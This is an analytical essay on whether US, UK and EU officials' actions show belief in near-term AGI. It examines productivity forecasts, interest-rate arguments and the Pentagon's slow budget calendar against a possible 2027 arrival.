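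Other parts of the plan suggest that officials were less sure AI would remain an ordinary tool. The plan asks the Labor Department to pay for retraining workers displaced by AI, and to set up a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". It also says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and calls for research to fix this.

The missing dates are also weak evidence of disbelief, because the plan has few dates at all. The think tank AEI complained that it set no timelines for its measures and that about a third of them had no lead agency. Its drafters were also aware of the forecasts. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview with Ball, who led the drafting and left the White House in August, covered how the president's term coincides with many forecasts of AGI.

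### The technical objections

Officials who doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027 had better arguments than GPT-5's reception. Kannegieter had set out several a year earlier, including one about the limits of training data. Analysts' median estimate was that high-quality public training data could run out by 2028, and copyright lawsuits could remove some of it sooner. Developers could generate artificial data but had no general way to check that it matched the real world, and much expert knowledge had never been written down.

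Another objection concerned reliability. A research system that invents facts even occasionally will build later work on them. If a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. In the same month as Sacks's post, METR reported that AI agents often wrote working code that was unusable as it stood because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. This supported Sacks's claim that people still had to check the output, and it meant that automatically scored benchmarks probably overstated the models' usefulness.

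Kannegieter also doubted that AI could automate AI research, which requires new ideas and experiments as well as code. In July 2024, the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning in unfamiliar situations, while people averaged 84%.

By the end of 2026, the data problem had not stopped progress. Labs had found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them use more computing power while answering, which Lehane had described in March 2025. According to an account that a reader quoted under Mowshowitz's post, labs also paid doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and built copies of websites for models to practise on. Kannegieter's point about unwritten expertise is harder to settle, because nobody has a list of what remains unrecorded.

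The reliability objection has weakened. By September 2026, OpenAI's "research intern" could complete multi-day research tasks, which a system can do only if it makes few serious mistakes or corrects them. But people still had to direct it, much as Sacks had described.

The White House's objection about automated research now applies only to full automation. GPT-6 Astra has contributed to new mathematics, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as the tool accelerating AI research in 2026. OpenAI's target date for a true automated researcher is still more than a year away.

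### If a takeoff had been two years away

If a takeoff were coming in 2027, an official in August 2025 would have seen almost exactly what Sacks saw. Suppose the signs he found missing would be absent 90% of the time if a takeoff were due in 2027, and 95% of the time if none were coming soon. Their absence should then lower a 10% belief in a 2027 takeoff only to about 9.5%. If the signs would be absent only 30% of the time before a takeoff due by the end of 2025, a 10% belief in that takeoff should fall to about 3%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Sacks had good grounds to reject the fastest forecasts and almost none to reject Anthropic's.

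The earliest signs of a takeoff would probably appear inside the labs, as AI took over more of their research, and the White House could see little of that work. Ball said that after working at the White House he did not know "tremendously more" about what went on inside frontier labs than his interviewer did. Public rankings were a poor substitute, because companies that all speed up together can remain close competitors, and an official who watched only the gaps between them could have missed the acceleration. In 2026, as coding agents sped up AI research, Anthropic led in those agents but OpenAI stayed close behind, according to Second Thoughts.

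## Official economic forecasts and the missing productivity surge

Officials who cannot see inside a frontier lab can still check its claims against economic data. If AI were already doing most intellectual work, output per hour would be rising very fast. Since 2022, US productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster than it did before the pandemic, but most economists who have studied the rise doubt that AI caused much of it. Budget forecasters in Washington and London expect AI to add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next few years.

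### What the forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that makes projections for the US Congress, published a ten-year baseline in February 2026 that assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). That sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy. Total factor productivity growth is output growth that more labour or capital cannot explain. If a firm produces 2% more with the same hours and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%.

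On that assumption, AI will leave US output in 2036 about 1% higher than it would otherwise be, according to Bove (2026) in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) still projects ordinary overall growth, averaging 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. In its summary of the baseline, CBO (2026) listed AI among several forces that offset one another. Slow growth in an ageing labour force holds output growth down.

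The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent forecaster, has raised the possibility of a much larger effect. In November 2025 it said AI could raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). Its main forecasts are more cautious. In the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), published in July, total factor productivity growth rises from 0.8% to 1.0% a year over ten years, partly because of AI and partly because the effects of Brexit fade. With more investment, overall productivity growth rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. Even if AI caused that entire 0.5-point rise, adding the 0.2 points the OBR expects from AI by the end of its five-year forecast would give 0.7 points, below the 0.8 it gave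 as a possibility in November.

The 0.2-point figure comes from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October. The OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity unchanged from March. It had finished most of its work on the economy by 8 September, two days after OpenAI announced its automated research intern.

Some people in the industry expect something of a different order. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, expects US productivity growth of about 2.5% a year. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Furman contrasting this with the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley imagine. The Trump administration expects the whole economy to grow by 3.0% a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026). Over ten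 years, these rates produce very different economies:

| Annual growth | Total growth over ten years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 20% | CBO's baseline, including AI |
| 1.9% | 21% | The baseline plus another 0.1 point |
| 3.0% | 34% | The Trump administration |
| 10% | 159% | The rate Furman attributes to some in Silicon Valley |

CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Doubling that allowance would make the US economy about 1% larger after ten years than in CBO's baseline, while growth of 10% a year would make it more than twice as large. No plausible adjustment to CBO's assumption would produce the second result, because the two forecasts assume different technologies.

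CBO (2026) explained in January that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. An unlikely boom barely moves the middle, so CBO's number does not show how likely it thinks the labs' claims are. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expects 1.8%. The middle outcome is still 1.8%, but the average is 2.9%. A government that sets its budget by the middle outcome can therefore ignore a possibility that its own forecasters take seriously. CBO also publishes ranges, but they are narrow by the labs' standards. It gives a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. With inflation near 2%, the top of that range is about 3% real growth.

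### Building a forecast from tasks

Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by working upwards from individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The central formula is short:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

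If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.1%. Acemoglu began with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Only some of those tasks would be profitable to automate, so he multiplied by 23%, a figure from a study of computer vision, which left 4.6% of tasks over ten years.

Acemoglu based his estimate of the cost saving on experiments in writing and customer support, in which AI reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little more than half the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on total costs was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He then cut the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success.

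The method is useful because readers can see which input to dispute. But its inputs describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024, and people who predict short timelines expect those inputs to change soon. If AI instead affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a total gain of 20%, or about 1.8 points a year for ten years. That total is 30 times Acemoglu's first answer. Anyone who cites a low estimate of this kind as evidence against a short timeline is assuming the conclusion, because the estimate depends on AI staying roughly as capable as it was.

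The formula also leaves out most of what would make advanced AI unusual. It counts savings on existing tasks, so it misses new products and firms that reorganise around AI. It also has no term for AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself, although the labs' boldest forecasts depend on this. Other omissions make the method too optimistic. The multiplication works well only for small changes. When some tasks become very cheap and others do not, the remaining tasks limit overall growth, and people spend a growing share of their income on services that AI has barely improved. For example, in a model from the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), health care, which makes up over 18% of the US economy, adopts AI slowly and becomes relatively more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere.

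Even economists who set out to explore large effects have stayed close to the official range. In the boldest of four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examined, total factor productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, the unemployment rate rises by two points, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They presented the scenarios as illustrations and declined to assign probabilities. None of the scenarios shows what the budget would look like if Anthropic were right about 2027.

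### What the Federal Reserve's economists found

Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, looked for AI's effects in data on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Their staff discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, does not represent the Federal Reserve's official views.

Their clearest findings concern the building of AI. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and AI model companies have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output. Demand for data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other components. Software prices have also risen, perhaps because products now include AI features. Together these increases raised overall inflation. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the paper, data-centre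 investment plans exceed $1 trillion, though spending on imports offsets part of the boost to the US economy.

AI adoption is growing quickly, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effects are harder to find. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but small, mixed effects on the labour market as a whole. This fits David Sacks's view in 2025 that predictions of mass job loss were overhyped. The researchers also judged AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI.

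In the paper's introduction, the economists say that AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects" and that most of the labour market transition probably lies ahead. They also cite evidence that the technology is improving quickly: new methods make models about three times more efficient each year, models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and AI has apparently resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An official could quote the paper's conclusion on productivity accurately and still mislead readers about what the economists expect.

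The evidence was also several months old when Carollo and colleagues published it on 12 November. They had done most of the analysis in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the recent productivity growth came from

US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year from 2022, according to *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese digest of an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the timing might suggest that AI caused the faster growth.

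CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* rejects the claim that AI caused the recent rise in productivity growth. During the pandemic, many firms kept more workers than they needed. Later they increased output at the usual pace while adding far fewer hours of work, which raises output per hour without any new technology. CSIS found that annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, enough to account for the whole rise in productivity growth. Growth in capital input also fell, which makes it less likely that AI was the reason firms hired less. Firms that were replacing workers with technology should have been investing more, though official statistics may miss much of their spending on software and reorganisation.

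Two further results in the digest support the CSIS account. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity rose by 2.5%, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard firms were using their workers and equipment. CSIS also found that labour hoarding during the pandemic explained which industries had improved, while none of the six measures of AI use it tested did.

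Other researchers think AI has played a somewhat larger role. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI. But a small group of industries produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the overall change. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) noted that productivity accelerated while AI investment was still small, but said AI could be adding to a rise that something else began. According to Gulf Times, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveys of the hours workers save with generative AI suggest that it may already have raised productivity.

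Furman estimates that labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since 2019, or about 14% altogether, and that AI contributed perhaps half a percentage point of that total. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no contribution from AI, and told Yicai that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

UK figures are just as hard to interpret. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6% between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6% before the pandemic. AI may not explain the acceleration, because growth in hotels and restaurants also accelerated, from 1.1% to 3.2%, and few people think AI has transformed those industries.

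Opinion therefore ranges only from no effect to an effect of about half a percent over several years. Both are far below what the lab leaders predict, so a government can judge their claims without settling the dispute. The dispute matters more for the budget. CSIS estimates that each 0.1-point error in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. It thinks CBO was too optimistic in counting on any gains from AI, though Anthropic would consider CBO's 0.1-point assumption far too low.

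### The administration's 3% forecast

The Trump administration has been more willing to count on AI when planning its finances. According to the Washington Examiner piece, AI appears to account for a significant part of its 3% growth forecast, which, together with tariffs and lower interest rates, helps it project that the deficit will halve over ten years. Yet the administration's AI Action Plan did not mention AGI.

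These positions can be consistent, because a person can think that AI will add a point a year to growth, as earlier technologies have done in good decades, and still think AGI is far away. Furman's forecast is close to that view. The administration seems to use AI more selectively in its arguments about interest rates. White House adviser Kevin Hassett argued that AI would let the economy grow without inflation, so the Federal Reserve could cut rates. Quartz reported that Kevin Warsh, who has since become Fed chair, supported the argument. Lawder and Cowan noted in their report on the February baseline that CBO's small allowance for AI weakened that case.

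The argument has some logic, because an economy that can produce more with the same workers has less upward pressure on prices. But Federal Reserve economists found that AI had raised inflation so far, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded that AI might slow inflation, though no such effect was evident yet. Over longer periods, the CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount.

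Higher interest rates would also reduce the budget gains. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But AI might also lengthen retirements, shift income from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital, and raise interest payments and defence spending. Those effects could offset more than half the gain. In the Washington Examiner model, faster growth increases the deficit. A government that budgets for AI's extra tax revenue but not for displaced workers or higher interest payments is relying on only the favourable part of the forecast.

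### Indicators that move sooner

Productivity is a lagging indicator. It moves only after the change it measures is well under way, while investment, revenue and adoption respond sooner.

Investment gives the strongest signal. By February 2026, large US technology companies had committed about $650 billion to AI infrastructure for the year. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimated that data centres could require investment equal to 3.6% of US GDP a year through 2032. Companies would not spend this much on a product they expected to stay marginal, but they might spend it on a very large software business, and some were persuaded by the same lab leaders whose claims are in question. The economic boost is also smaller than the headlines suggest. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the buildout had raised US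 GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%.

The labs' revenue is better evidence that AI is useful now than that AGI is near. Customers pay for what a model can do today, and a good coding assistant could earn a great deal without being close to doing all intellectual work.

Adoption surveys are crude, but they favour the sceptics. About 18% of US firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Productivity Boom Has Arrived. AI May Not Be the Reason* (2026). That was more than triple the share in early 2024, but part of the increase probably came from a change in the survey question. In the UK, 30% of businesses used some form of AI in September 2026, double the share two years earlier. These surveys count a firm where one employee drafts emails with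 a chatbot the same as a firm where AI writes most of the code. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, suggests that company announcements will be another early sign, because firms will be eager to publicise gains from AI once they have them.

### Would interest rates already have risen?

Sceptics have a more sophisticated economic argument, from *AGI and the EMH* (2023) by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish. The paper argues that if investors believed in short timelines, interest rates would rise before AGI arrived. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or to be killed by AI, have less reason to save now, so fewer would lend and more would want to borrow.

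A standard formula shows how large the effect should be:

Real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth)

The real rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting, say 1% a year. Dislike of uneven consumption measures how strongly people want to even out good and bad years, and economists often set it near one. The formula then gives a real rate of 2.8% if expected growth is 1.8%, and 11% if expected growth is 10%. The Washington Examiner piece puts the actual real rate on US government debt at about 2.2%, so investors do not expect a decade of 10% growth.

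Inflation-adjusted yields on ten-year UK government bonds rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point between March and October 2026, and similar yields rose across the G7. The OBR thought higher energy prices were partly responsible, and noted that some commentators also blamed large deficits and competition for funds from AI investment. According to the Minneapolis Fed, weak housing investment in the United States has so far offset the upward pressure on rates from data centres.

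The argument is strong against the claim that markets expect AGI soon, but it is weaker evidence against AGI itself. Suppose investors see a 14% chance that growth will stay at 1.8% for five years and then jump to 10% for the next five. In that scenario, growth averages 5.9% over the decade, 4.1 points above normal. Weighted by its 14% probability, the scenario raises ten-year rates by about 0.6 points. Energy prices and budget deficits can easily move rates by that much, so low rates cannot rule out a chance of AGI high enough to justify some preparation. Foreign money could also hold US rates down, as Dynan and colleagues point out.

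Bond investors also have no inside knowledge of the labs. They read the same official forecasts and productivity figures as everyone else, so bond prices that reassure a finance ministry may partly reflect the ministry's own views.

### If the surge were a year away

Earlier technologies suggest that productivity figures would give little warning. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Firms need time to learn how to use a new tool, and their productivity can fall while they learn. Furman says some firms are at this stage with AI, because they have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet produced more. He thinks most firms have not adopted AI on a large scale, and that perhaps 10% have made significant gains.

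Recognising a lasting change takes longer still. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) say a period of high productivity growth is usually obvious only with hindsight. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* puts the probability that the United States has entered such a period at 25%.

Even estimates of past productivity growth can be inaccurate. In September 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics changed how it estimates working hours, mainly by counting annual leave more fully. This raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%. This 0.6-point revision is three times the contribution the OBR expects from AI. The OBR noted that output per worker, which matters more for the budget, had barely changed. But if statisticians can miss 0.6 points a year for over a decade,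 they cannot detect 0.1 or 0.2 points from AI as it happens.

Suppose the official figures of late 2026 had a 95% chance of showing no surge from AI if powerful AI were due in 2027, and a 98% chance if it were not. Seeing no surge should then lower someone's estimate of the probability that powerful AI is due in 2027 only from 10% to 9.7%. CBO had even less evidence in February 2026, since its baseline reflected economic developments only up to early December 2025. The agency would almost certainly have made a similar forecast whether or not Anthropic was right about 2027.

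The delay can't explain the missing surge indefinitely. Systems that match Nobel Prize winners and work alone for weeks should spread faster than computers did, because they need no new factories and can help firms install them. If such systems had been in wide use for three years, it would be surprising to see no effect on productivity. Suppose the chance of seeing no effect is 20% in that case and 95% if the systems don't exist. Seeing no effect would then lower a 10% belief in the systems to about 2%. By 2030, growth of 2% a year would therefore be strong evidence against Anthropic's forecast, unless AGI turned out to matter as little to the economy as Altman has sometimes suggested.

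## Defence and budget calendars set against a one-year forecast

Even a government that believes a short timeline may be unable to fund a response in time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. But a new programme proposed to the US Department of Defense in December 2026 would normally receive its first money in October 2028.

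### How an idea becomes money

The Pentagon decides its spending through Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), a process that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in an earlier form in 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes its four stages. In planning, policy officials and military chiefs turn national strategy into guidance on what the armed forces should buy and what they should give up. In programming, each service and agency writes a five-year plan for its people, equipment and money. In budgeting, they turn the first year of that plan into a detailed request, which usually reaches the White House budget office in December and Congress in February. In execution, they spend the money, starting with the fiscal year on 1 October.

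The cycle for any one year typically begins more than two years before the Pentagon expects to spend the money. According to the House Budget Committee, a single annual request occupies 50,000 people, runs to 30,000 pages and takes up to four years of work. In December 2026 the request for fiscal year 2028 was almost finished. The defense secretary can still order changes at that stage, but a new programme would normally have to wait for the 2029 request:

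| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An official proposes a new AI programme as the 2028 request goes to the White House |
| February 2027 | Congress receives the 2028 request, without the new programme |
| During 2027 | The armed services and agencies work the programme into their plans for 2029 |
| December 2027 | The 2029 request goes to the White House |
| February 2028 | Congress receives the 2029 request |
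| October 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins, and spending can start if Congress has passed the budget |

Sayer (2024), who was executive director of a commission that Congress had set up to review the process, gave a rule of thumb for these delays in *Defense Resourcing for the Future*. Sayer told an audience that to start something new in fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon needed to have had the idea in 2023 or earlier. By the same rule, a new start in fiscal year 2027 required an idea in 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast therefore gave enough warning only if officials believed it almost immediately.

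Even then, the money would have been late, because fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year defence budget. Williams (2026), in *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*, reported that new programmes were on hold until December. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee said on 23 November that Congress still had to settle the year's funding. When a budget is late, the Pentagon runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally forbids it to start anything new. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal year 2025 was the first that the US military spent entirely under one. If a stopgap covers only the first three months of fiscal year 2029, the proposal from December 2026 will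 get its money in January 2029, the month President Trump's term ends.

Until a late spending bill is finished, members of Congress can still add money that the Pentagon did not request, so a programme could in principle start during 2027. Its supporters would have to persuade legislators instead of Pentagon planners.

### What would come too late

If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives sometime in 2027, money for the December 2026 proposal will come nine to 21 months after the AI does. That is too late for anything that has to be working before then, such as a secure data centre for testing the new systems or a programme to protect military networks from them.

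Officials can reorganise much faster than they can fund something new. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for creating it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In November, the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but kept its mission and programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

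Some of the Pentagon's legal deadlines for AI are as slow as its budget. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, an annual law that sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to create a team to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the method isn't due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, although labs release new frontier models many times a year. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used solely for research are excluded. The requirement therefore wouldn't cover a very powerful model used by only 50 specialists.

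### The AI futures steering committee

The same act contains Congress's most direct instruction to the Pentagon about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the defense secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer.

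The committee has to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. It must also:

- analyse forecasts of AI progress over several time horizons, and the technologies that could lead to AGI;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it;
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including their ability to override it;
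- estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department will need, and set measurable goals that can guide its budget.

*S. 2604* (2025), the bill that first proposed the committee, named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress left AGI undefined, although Lawfare notes that an earlier version of the act defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee can therefore choose its own threshold, and lab leaders' thresholds differ enough to change the forecast date of AGI by years.

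The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. The report is due after the 2028 budget request has gone to the White House, but in time to influence the 2029 request. The committee closes on 31 December 2027, nine months before anyone can spend money from the 2029 request.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so this is weak evidence of inaction. They were more worried that the committee would lack resources, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its senior members might also delegate the work to people with less authority, who would write a report that satisfied Congress but put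 off the hard questions. But similar committees have prompted real changes at the Pentagon in software and autonomous systems.

To keep the committee's work moving, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth in a March 2026 letter for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted the committee to study whether AI could speed up its own development enough to give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect a Chinese attempt to do this. Without endorsing a date, he wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for several possibilities.

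### Europe's plan for the 2030s

The European Commission faces the same mismatch on a larger scale. In May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed a European Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and AI. The package includes a law intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, between 2031 and 2033. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the whole package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, and that the Commission had not yet settled how to finance it.

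If capacity grew at a steady rate from June 2026, it would be only 27% to 39% higher by the end of 2027. The real increase will probably be smaller, because the EU has to pass the law first and builders need time to get land and power.

The slow schedule is consistent with the Commission expecting short timelines, because data centres would still be useful in 2032 if AGI arrived in 2027, and perhaps more valuable than before. But a government that expected AGI in 2027 would also want something that worked by then, such as guaranteed access to other countries' models. Nine days after the Commission presented the package, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. A building programme that ends in the 2030s was too slow to help the European hospitals and companies that lost access.

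### Disbelief, or nowhere to record a belief

A budget line lists a programme, an amount and a year, but not a probability. An official who sees a 14% chance that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 can only request the programme, request a smaller one, or leave it out. Ten-year fiscal baselines also hide unlikely outcomes. Even an official who was certain about 2027 would have missed the deadline for the 2028 request.

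Outsiders therefore learn very little about officials' beliefs from a missing budget line. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that senior officials believe the 2027 forecast. If the 2028 request would include no programme based on the forecast 98% of the time when officials believe it and 100% of the time when they don't, the omission should lower the observer's estimate only to 29.6%.

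A government's failure to issue an order it could sign in a week is much better evidence of disbelief than a gap in a five-year plan. Suppose officials would take no such quick action 40% of the time if they believed the forecast and 90% of the time if they didn't. Seeing no action would then lower the estimated probability that they believe it from 30% to 16%.

By that standard, the Pentagon's record is ambiguous. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defence Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its users' goals. But he would also want to move quickly if he thought AI was merely useful for today's wars. Congress's steering committee is a clearer sign that some legislators take AGI seriously, though a committee is also an easy way to show concern.

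### The case for planning slowly

The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), the body Sayer worked for, wanted to replace the process but found many strengths in it. The process gives many people a chance to object, which slows decisions but helps leaders compare alternatives and defend their choices in Congress. It makes them consider what a programme will cost in later years as well as the first. Unlike some US allies' processes, it also produces unclassified documents that let taxpayers and companies see what the military plans to buy.

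Spending quickly can also waste money. The Pentagon has to commit most of its operating funds within the year, and the commission found that this can lead to a spending spree on low-priority items in the final weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued that munitions, drones and shipbuilding needed steady increases, and that one-time infusions of cash would not be enough. If the government had funded every promise AI researchers made, it would have spent money on the ones that led to the field's "winters".

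A delay filters out bad ideas, which is valuable as long as the good ones are still useful afterwards. Suppose the Pentagon receives ten urgent proposals that cost 1 unit each, and two years later nine have proved worthless and one is worth 20. Funding all ten at once costs 10 and returns 20, a gain of 10, while waiting and funding only the good one gains 19. But if the event the good proposal was meant for has already happened by then, waiting gains nothing. Most military equipment can be delayed, since a ship that is useful in 2027 will usually be useful in 2029, but preparations for the arrival of a new kind of AI may no longer be useful two years later.

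Delay was also among the complaints the commission heard most consistently. One Pentagon leader told it that the time needed to approve and distribute money gave America's adversaries an advantage in innovation. Breaking Defense reported that critics thought the two-year lead time kept the department from buying technologies such as software and AI quickly enough. Sayer's presentation allowed three to five years for the change to a reformed system, so even if the Pentagon had started in March 2024, it would have finished between 2027 and 2029.

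### Tools that work faster

The simplest fast option is to move money that Congress has already approved. According to Sayer, a formal transfer between research and procurement takes about three months or longer, while a new budget cycle takes two years or more. The Pentagon can make smaller transfers without asking Congress first, and the commission wanted to raise the limit on these for research to $25 million. That is about 0.002% of the $1.07 trillion that Senate appropriators recommended for 2027, enough for a team of testers but not for a large data centre. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations*, the commission also proposed letting the Pentagon carry 5% of its operating funds into a second year, which would create a modest reserve.

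For larger sums, Congress can pass a supplemental budget or use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Both routes avoid the Pentagon's calendar but still depend on Congress's schedule. The administration's $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027 relied partly on reconciliation. Daniels (2026) was still following both routes in August in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, and by late November Senator Chris Coons thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation.

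Presidents can act faster when they don't need new money. On 5 June 2026, a national security memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced AI models from several suppliers. The deadline was 3 October, eight months before the Pentagon's assessment method was due under the authorisation act. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how officials would reconcile the two deadlines. A fast order can therefore give a department new purchasing rules before it has an agreed way to assess what it buys.

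Emergency powers carry a greater risk of abuse. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct private companies to serve national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused unrestricted military use of its models. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Representative Whitesides (2026) objected that such pressure would sidestep congressional oversight and discourage companies from cooperating. The rules for autonomous weapons offer a better compromise. The deputy secretary can waive the usual reviews for an "urgent military need", but the 2026 authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of the waiver within 30 days and explain the reason for it.

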